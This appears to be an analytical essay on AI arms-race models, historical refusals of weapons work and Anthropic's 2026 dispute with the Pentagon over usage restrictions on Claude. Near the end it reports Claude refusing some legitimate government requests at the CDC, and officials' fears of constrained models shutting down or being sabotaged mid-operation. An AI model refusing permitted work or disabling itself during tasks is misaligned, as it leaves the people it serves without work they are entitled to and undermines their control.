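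*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by letting the players respond to each other. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Armies also revise their choices over decades, so this model is probably the better guide to a lasting constraint on weapons. The older model may fit better just before a war, when there may be no time to respond.

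How dangerous does a race have to be before self-interest stops it? In the simplest case, where the risk per year is constant once the firms outrun safety research, Fudenberg and Koh's firms do better holding back together than racing together when that risk exceeds

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*).

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, *α* is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. If racing together raises profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at 40% of full speed, the threshold is a 6% risk of disaster a year. Each firm must still resist the temptation to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that both firms race when the danger is low and that racing is unstable when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. The model leaves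 out direct development costs and harm to outsiders.

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND get a similar result for two identical countries. Each chooses between a normal and an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one develops AGI. They race when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still race. The model assumes that both countries perceive the same risks and that governments direct their firms, so it doesn't account for a supplier that refuses.

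Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries, one of which starts ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that a pause carries none. Depending on how bad the catastrophe would be, both countries may pause, both may race, or each may pause only if it trusts the other. In some cases, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. The tables above can't produce that outcome, but it seems plausible for weapons, since a weaker state might see dropping human approval as its easiest way to catch up. The researchers concede that self-interest may not be enough without a way to verify an agreement. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence.

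The economist David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that greater danger does not produce restraint once a race is under way. Suppose that going first is worth 10, coming second is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe whoever goes first, with a loss of 100 for each country. The expected loss from catastrophe is 20 either way, so going first is worth −10 and coming second is worth −20, and each country wants to go first. If the loss were 1,000 instead, both values would fall by 180 and each country would still want to go first.

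Tan lists autonomous weapons as a plausible example of such a race, but they fit only partly. A drone that attacks its own side's trucks harms only the army that launched it, so the harm doesn't cancel out. One of Tan's remedies for the AGI race is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, and armies already bear the damage from friendly fire. An accident that starts a war, however, hurts both sides. Self-interest may therefore make armies more careful to avoid friendly fire than to avoid starting a war by accident.

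A company that slows down to set an example may also find that its rivals only partly follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that race through the last stage of development in 18 months but would take 69 months under a common rule. In the model, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so it achieves much less than the rule would. Audits that set no speed limit don't slow the race at all. Gan set the strength of competition to produce an assumed pace, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its real size. The model also counts only the companies' own losses.

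All these models give a large advantage to whoever gets ahead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that military AI has no finish line, because rivals copy each other's advances quickly. A country could win for good only by using its lead to cripple its rival. If they are right, a safety constraint usually puts a country at only a temporary disadvantage, and a smaller one than race models suggest. But a country already at war could lose territory in that time.

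People may not weigh these risks as the models assume, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose in each round between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected players to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one, with odds more than 80% higher in the fullest version of the analysis. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence for that was weak. The researchers hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and the participants were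 volunteers rather than military decision-makers. Still, the results are some reason to doubt that officials would calmly compare *s* − *c* with *d*.

### Pressure to skip the tests

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, often by more than 10% a year, and AI research made up only about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. He worries that countries will believe they are in a race and field AI systems before they have finished testing them. He also made this point in a 2019 article on the website of CNAS, where he now directs research.

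In the game, if the true competitive loss is 2 but both armies think it is 9, both will drop a constraint that each would have been better off keeping. Exaggerated claims about a rival's progress can therefore make weapons less safe even if the rival has done nothing.

Scharre's main example of skipped testing is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said meeting a funding deadline had been more important than completing the tests.

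The Osprey's developers were trying to meet a deadline, and they don't seem to have been racing a foreign rival. This is a problem for Scharre because it suggests that militaries skip tests even without a race. It is a bigger problem for the argument that safety constraints are cheap, since self-interest should prevent a crash that kills 19 of a military's own people. Self-interest probably failed because a military is not a single decision-maker. A delay would have hurt the manager immediately, while the people aboard bore the risk of a crash. Militaries also get used to accidents. Scharre reports that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, so the Pentagon may put a lower value on avoiding them than outsiders would expect.

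Newer evidence suggests that belief in a race affects attitudes to testing. In a speech in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers to AI that the Pentagon now treats as "operational risks". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth set up a team that can waive requirements not written into law and ordered monthly reports on how fast the department deploys AI. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

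Hegseth's orders cover all military AI, including office chatbots, so they don't show that anyone has skipped tests on a weapon. But if the cheap-constraints argument is right, we should expect a defence secretary to see testing as a way to get better weapons, and Hegseth described it as an obstacle. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not statute, and it is unclear whether the new team could waive them.

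Speed on the battlefield creates a different kind of pressure. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Requiring human approval might put an army at a disadvantage of 2 against slow drones and 9 against fast ones, so one side's automation can make a constraint that the other side willingly kept too damaging to keep. Scharre compares this to high-speed share trading, where algorithms have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading during a crash, but nobody has the authority to suspend a war. He expects such a change in warfare to take decades.

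Scharre recommends that governments invest in testing, share some information with rivals about how they test, and stop announcing an arms race. Spending on test facilities may reassure a rival more than a speech does, because a government that planned to skip testing would have little reason to build the facilities. This could help in the stag hunt, where each army will keep the constraint if it is confident enough that the other will, but in the prisoner's dilemma an army does better by dropping the constraint even when it is certain its rival will keep it.

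### Constraints that exist only in software

Armies can escape the prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly and can catch each other cheating. Suppose North and South play the game with *d* = 9 every year, and each values a payoff next year at 90% of the same payoff now. If both keep the constraint forever, each gets 3 a year, which is worth 30 in total today. An army that secretly drops it gets 9 a year until its rival finds out and drops it too, after which both get 0. Cheating is worth about 24 if discovery takes three years, which is less than keeping the constraint is worth, but about 31 if discovery takes four. Hidden progress undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model for the same reason.

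Four years may be optimistic for human approval. Inspectors can count missiles and measure warships, but whether a drone waits for a person may depend on one line of code. An observer on the ground can't tell a strike that an officer approved from one that software chose. Inspectors who read the code would learn how the weapon finds its targets and perhaps how to fool it, and its owner could load a different version as soon as they left. A government could hand over records of each approval, but it could forge them. Testing is somewhat easier to check because it requires ranges and staff, although outsiders would struggle to tell whether the tests were any good.

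In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems look so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example with special hardware, watermarks that others can check, or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts, which would give them more influence than refusing one at a time. But hardware that identifies a drone as military doesn't show whether a person approves its attacks.

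A state that can't prove what its software does could try to make its promise believable in other ways. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or spend money that only a restrained country would want to spend. Because a rival might believe the present government is sincere but still worry about the next one, they also consider measures that make the feared action difficult or impossible whoever is in power.

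For a drone, such a measure might be an onboard computer too weak to recognise targets, so the drone has to send pictures to a person and wait for an order. Inspectors could check a chip more easily than code, and replacing the chips in thousands of drones would take longer than updating their software. But that drone would be useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio, so the version of human approval that is easiest to verify may also put its user at the largest competitive disadvantage.

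## Earlier refusals by scientists and companies

A few earlier refusals of military work by scientists and companies are documented well enough to show what the government did next. The hydrogen bomb is probably the hardest test of the substitution argument, because in 1949 so few people could design nuclear weapons that a government could not replace scientists who refused simply by offering higher pay.

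### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to respond with an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb would use an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs, chaired the advisory group.

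All eight advisers at the meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six wrote that the bomb "should never be produced" because it might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The advisers thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but that the United States could retaliate well enough with the atomic bombs it already had.

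President Truman overruled them and, on 31 January 1950, ordered the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that in March, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, Truman secretly approved preparations for mass production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. He could ignore the advice with little consequence, but he still needed physicists to build the bomb.

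### Recruiting without the famous physicists

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War, told the laboratory's director in February 1950 that developing the hydrogen bomb was "morally wrong", but added that a war might change his mind. Julian Schwinger was unwilling to come to Los Alamos, and Richard Feynman turned down a plea from John Wheeler, his former teacher. The director blamed the trouble with recruiting partly on Oppenheimer, Bethe and others, who lacked enthusiasm and influenced their colleagues. This looks like one of the spirals Glover described, in which one person's refusal changes what others do.

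Kenneth Ford, who joined the H-bomb project as a 24-year-old graduate student, recalls only three senior physicists who came to work on it full-time: Wheeler, Lothar Nordheim and Edward Teller, the bomb's main advocate. His account in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) attributes the rest of the work to people who had stayed at Los Alamos after the war, very young recruits and a few brilliant part-time consultants. The young recruits were not necessarily worse. Fermi considered one of them, Richard Garwin, the best student he had ever had.

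According to Bethe's *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, the number of theorists at Los Alamos rose from 22 to 35 during 1950. When Bethe visited that April to defend the advisers' view, almost everyone there was hostile to it. Most of the objectors had left weapons work after the war or never returned to it, so those still at the laboratory were mostly willing.

Many of the refusals also did not last long. Bethe and other opponents agreed to consult on the bomb soon after the Korean War began in June 1950. Bethe hoped to prove that nobody could build it, which would have made both sides safer. Fermi helped with the calculations less than a year after condemning the weapon. An engineer who refuses to work on autonomous weapons in peacetime might change their mind just as quickly if a war began.

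### Did the refusals delay the bomb?

Teller's original design would not have worked. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that it needed far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller's group had calculated. Further work by Ulam and Fermi suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. In early 1951 Ulam and Teller came up with a different design, which used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel. The United States tested it on 1 November 1952, three years after the advisers signed their report, and the explosion had the force of ten million tons of TNT.

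In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), Bethe denied that there had been any delay in developing the hydrogen bomb. He argued that until 1951, extra people would only have worked on a design that was bound to fail. In his history of the programme, he adds that it also had to wait for better atomic bombs and faster computers. Teller, by contrast, had complained in 1952 that progress since Truman's order had been slower than national security required. Neither was impartial. Bethe had himself refused to work on the bomb and was defending Oppenheimer, a friend, while Teller had just moved to a rival laboratory he had pushed to create.

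Bethe's argument is convincing for engineers, who had nothing to build until the theory was right, but weaker for theorists. Ulam found the flaw on his own initiative, without a fast computer and with one colleague to help, so a few more people of that quality might have found the flaw or the new design sooner. Wheeler told Feynman that the shortage of people to develop and assess ideas was terrifying. But only 13 months passed between Truman's order and the new design. Even if a full team would have found the design on its first day, which is very unlikely, the refusals delayed the design by only those 13 months.

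Ulam, whom Galison and Bernstein quote, thought it conceited for scientists to believe that a project would fail without them. He was making the substitution argument, though he was perhaps the least replaceable person on the project after Teller. Bethe considered the new design a stroke of genius that nobody could have planned, so a refusal by Ulam or Teller might have delayed the bomb more than anyone else's, although nobody could have known that in 1950.

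The refusals do not seem to have affected the hydrogen bomb program. Bethe proposed a very large atomic bomb as a substitute, and the United States tested one in November 1952, but only as a backup.

Truman could have achieved a longer delay by taking the advice. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed Teller's rival laboratory, estimated in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the Soviet Union would probably have tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1957 or 1958 instead of 1955, because it would not have had an American test to learn from. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet test would still have come in 1955, and the American one within a few months of it. If York was right, restraint would have set the United States back much less than Truman feared. But York wrote long before the Soviet archives opened and had to guess how Soviet scientists would have behaved.

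After several scientists accused Oppenheimer of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, Truman did not reappoint him as an adviser in 1952. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance, partly because he had opposed the bomb. Officials were therefore penalizing refusal decades before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Six thousand signatures against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against nuclear missiles that would be based largely in space. Critics called it Star Wars. By 1986 more than 6,500 academics had pledged not to take money from the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. About 3,700 were faculty members and the rest were graduate students. The signatories included 57% of the faculty at the top 20 US physics departments.

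The programme still had far more applicants than it could fund. Its university office received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and had money for about 300. Even if 57% of those applicants had withdrawn as well, more than four would have remained for each grant. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who spoke for the campaign, conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do the work.

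James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, said the pledge would have no impact because most signatories worked in irrelevant fields. He had an obvious reason to say so, but his point is sound. A physicist who studies distant galaxies and never planned to apply gives up nothing by signing. The 57% therefore measures opinion among leading physicists and probably overstates how much useful expertise the programme lost.

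The organisers wanted to deny the programme prestige as well as labour. Their pledge, which the American Physical Society has published, warned that researchers who took part would lend their universities' names to the programme and help it win support in Congress. A government can replace a laser physicist more easily than a university with Cornell's reputation. Kogut, one of the organisers, claims in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the campaign persuaded many members of Congress, but an organiser is not a neutral judge.

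Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative never produced the shield he wanted. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the scientists' boycott of the initiative, describes the result as a much larger research programme without a working weapon. It is hard to credit the boycott with this, because the physics was extremely difficult and the Cold War ended before anyone had solved it. Autonomous weapons such as the Harpy already work, so scientists and companies boycotting them could not count on the technology failing.

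### Google and Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the case people cite most often in arguments about AI companies. The Pentagon wanted software to analyse video from surveillance drones. Google had taken the work through another contractor, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its role. After the news broke in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract (Metz, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018), and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Google's head of cloud computing, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

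Managers had told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, while Android Authority cited reports of about $15 million. Either sum was tiny for Google, but leaked documents showed that executives had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. The company was therefore giving up mostly future sales.

The employees had more power over Google than Google had over the Pentagon. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been bad for the company. If thousands of engineers had left, Google would have had to replace them across its whole business, most of which had nothing to do with the military. The Pentagon had to replace only one supplier on one project, with nine months' notice.

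In December 2019, nine months after Google's contract on Maven was due to end, journalists reported that Palantir had taken over the work (AI News, 2019). Palantir may have started earlier. The project may also have continued in the meantime, because Google had said it was supplying only open-source software, which the Pentagon could keep using without Google. There is no good public evidence of whether Google's withdrawal delayed Maven, or for how long.

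It is also unclear whether the change of supplier made the software better or worse. Google had assured its staff that its work would not operate drones or launch weapons. Palantir, whose chief executive has argued for building military AI, probably had less reason to want that limit. This would fit Luckey's warning about less principled replacements, but the case is weak evidence for it without a comparison of the software before and after the change.

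### The boycott of KAIST

In the same spring, AI researchers from 30 countries threatened to boycott KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a research centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean media reported that the centre's projects included unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, had been asking KAIST about the centre since early March. His *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) announced that its signatories would stop working with the university until it promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

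Shin gave that promise almost at once. The Engineer quoted him as saying that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". The researchers called off the boycott.

None of the other refusals got a promise about autonomous weapons so quickly. The researchers could refuse to visit KAIST, host its academics or join its projects, although they did not work there and so could not deprive the centre of staff. A university that wants an international reputation needs all three kinds of contact. The same threat would have had little effect on Hanwha, which sells to armies.

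It is much less clear that anything changed in the laboratory. According to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, Walsh had heard that the centre was working on four autonomous weapons, including a submarine, and at first complained that KAIST had left some questions unanswered. KAIST gave up nothing by promising if the reports were wrong, and if they were right, Hanwha or a government laboratory could have continued the projects. Under the promise's wording, a university could also argue that human supervision counts as meaningful human control, and nobody arranged inspections.

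### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's 2025 decision concerned surveillance, but it is a useful example of what happens when a company enforces a usage policy against a military. In August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians, and hired a law firm to investigate. In September the company's president, Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

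By then the unit, known as Unit 8200, had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands. It seems to have done so within days of the newspaper's report, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which relayed the reporting, noted that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military had commented. Microsoft made its announcement about seven weeks after the first report. That may be a reasonable time for lawyers to establish the facts, but it also gave the unit plenty of time to move the recordings.

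Few cloud companies can store so much data, but the customer needs only one of them, as in the three-firm example. Even if all of them had refused, the Israeli military could have bought its own servers. Microsoft also cut off AI services, which may have been harder to replace. How much the unit used them, and what it replaced them with, is not public.

Microsoft's refusal was also narrow. The company continued to supply other products to the Israeli defence ministry, including some for military purposes, as Amnesty International pointed out. Employees had protested for months against Microsoft's wider role in the war, and a dozen were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab. Unlike Google, whose managers had given in to their staff in 2018, Microsoft disciplined protesters and enforced its terms only where journalists had documented a breach.

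Still, Microsoft could remotely switch off a military customer's services, whereas nobody could disable a bomb after handing it over. The White House's 2026 memorandum on military AI would remove this power in the United States.

### How long Google's promise lasted

In 2018 Google also published principles for its use of AI, in which it promised not to develop weapons, certain kinds of surveillance, or technology that undermines human rights. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes the promise as a response to the outcry over Maven. Google deleted the promise on 4 February 2025.

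Google's old AI principles listed weapons under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025). *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (The Star, 2025) reports that Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. The new principles do not rule out any type of weapon. Building an autonomous weapon that Google's lawyers considered legal would have broken the old pledge but might be allowed under the new one.

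Google explained the change in a blog post by two executives, one of them Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. This is close to Karp's argument that adversaries will build military AI anyway. Fortune (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a political motive, though a company seeking defence contracts would have had commercial reasons under any president.

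Google employees could not repeat their 2018 success when the company signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon in 2026. They objected again, but Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that their leverage was now limited. Google's promise had depended on pressure from employees, and it did not last long after their influence declined.

Google's promise lasted less than seven years. A promise that short can still be worth having if governments use the time, but diplomats at the United Nations discussed autonomous weapons throughout that period and had not agreed on a treaty when Google dropped its promise.

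### Refusals that nobody hears about

Five cases are too few to estimate how often a refusal works, and far from a random sample. Each became public because somebody protested, leaked documents or later opened an archive. Suppose that suppliers refuse 20 weapons projects. In 12 of them an official quietly drops the idea, and in the other 8 the work continues and newspapers report the dispute. Anyone who counted the newspaper stories would conclude that refusal never stops a project, although it stopped 12 of the 20.

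The famous cases could also make refusal look more effective than it is. If a firm declines to bid for a contract and a competitor quickly takes it, no journalist will write about it, and such cases may be very common. Some refusals leave no record even inside a government, because an official who expects nobody to build a weapon may never propose it. It is therefore hard to say whether the famous cases make refusal look weaker or stronger than it is.

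Secrecy makes the delays especially hard to measure. The government kept the advisers' report on the hydrogen bomb secret until 1974, and Bethe waited almost three decades to publish the history he wrote in 1954. Historians now have the letters, minutes and staff numbers, so they can debate whether the refusals delayed that programme by 13 months or not at all. If Project Maven's records stay secret as long as the advisers' report did, they will become public in about 2043.

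## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response in 2026

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon left a much fuller public record than Google's withdrawal from Maven, because Anthropic sued and the government had to file its documents in court. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. A month later, a second court ruled for the Pentagon. The two courts disagreed about the law and the government's motives, but much less about what had happened.

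### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The Pentagon did not seem to object to these limits at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

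In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

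| Use of the model | Anthropic's terms | "All lawful uses" |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ranking targets for a person to approve | Apparently allowed | Allowed |
| Controlling a lethal autonomous weapon | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Allowed if lawful |

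The "lawful" limit is loose for weapons because Directive 3000.09 does not ban any class of autonomous weapon and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. Under the Pentagon's terms, Claude could have controlled any weapon that passed the department's own review or received a waiver.

Anthropic's limit was weak in a different way, because it existed only in the contract. Anthropic cannot see what military users type into Claude. It also cannot change or shut down a copy that the Pentagon has installed, whereas Microsoft could switch off an Israeli unit's cloud services remotely. If the Pentagon had accepted the two exceptions and then ignored them, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak.

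### The reasons each side gave

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that autonomous weapons may prove vital for national defence, but that current models are too unreliable to control them. In a 15 January email to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, he wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

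Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable is easier to believe because a company loses sales by admitting that its product can't do a job. But Lin's order reports only Anthropic's judgement, with no error rates, and neither court had to decide whether the claim was true.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because it thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model would remove its objection to weapons but could make the surveillance problem worse.

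According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that he had other vendors who would never hold such a veto. He later wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and a commander cannot easily plan around limits that a company might interpret differently during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to that uncertainty.

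Michael cited missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to react. He also told the court that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in military decisions beyond its two restrictions, and the proposed calls seem to have been an offer to relax those restrictions. But the offer may have backfired because, unlike a flat ban, it would require a general to wait for a company's answer while a missile was on its way.

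Missile defence is also an odd example to argue over. The Phalanx gun has shot at missiles for decades without a language model, and the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons excluded systems that only defend against other weapons. It is unclear whether "lethal autonomous warfare" would have covered an interceptor, since the missile it hits has nobody aboard. If missile defence had been the only problem, a narrower definition could probably have solved it.

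The Pentagon's last reason was distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect the episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that it raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei assured the department that the company did not object to that use.

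### The February deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

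These threats are hard to reconcile, because a government is unlikely to force a supplier to sell to it if it considers that supplier too dangerous to buy from. Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The threat to force sales also bears on the substitution argument, because a government that can easily replace a supplier has little reason to make it keep selling, yet Hegseth said he had many other vendors. He may, however, have been making every threat he could think of.

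Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, got six months to phase it out. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that period. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do this.

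On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes. Challenges under the newer one can go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

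| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Judge Lin, in San Francisco | The D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | The judges left it in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The judges upheld it on 25 September, 2–1 |

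In March, Lin rejected "the Orwellian notion" that the government may label an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, after weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. It agreed to hear the case quickly.

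By August the government had changed its explanation. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access a copy of Claude after delivery, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it. Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

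Lin also found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had not given milder measures the serious consideration that the statute requires. The Pentagon's regulations call for its intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael had written the assessment while negotiating the contract. Above all, Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

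The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But they held that a supplier needs no bad motive to be a risk under the 2018 law, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the judges noted several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked.

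Lin's order describes one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This is a better example of clumsy software than of a company overruling its customer, though a soldier whose software refuses an urgent request may not care about the difference. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

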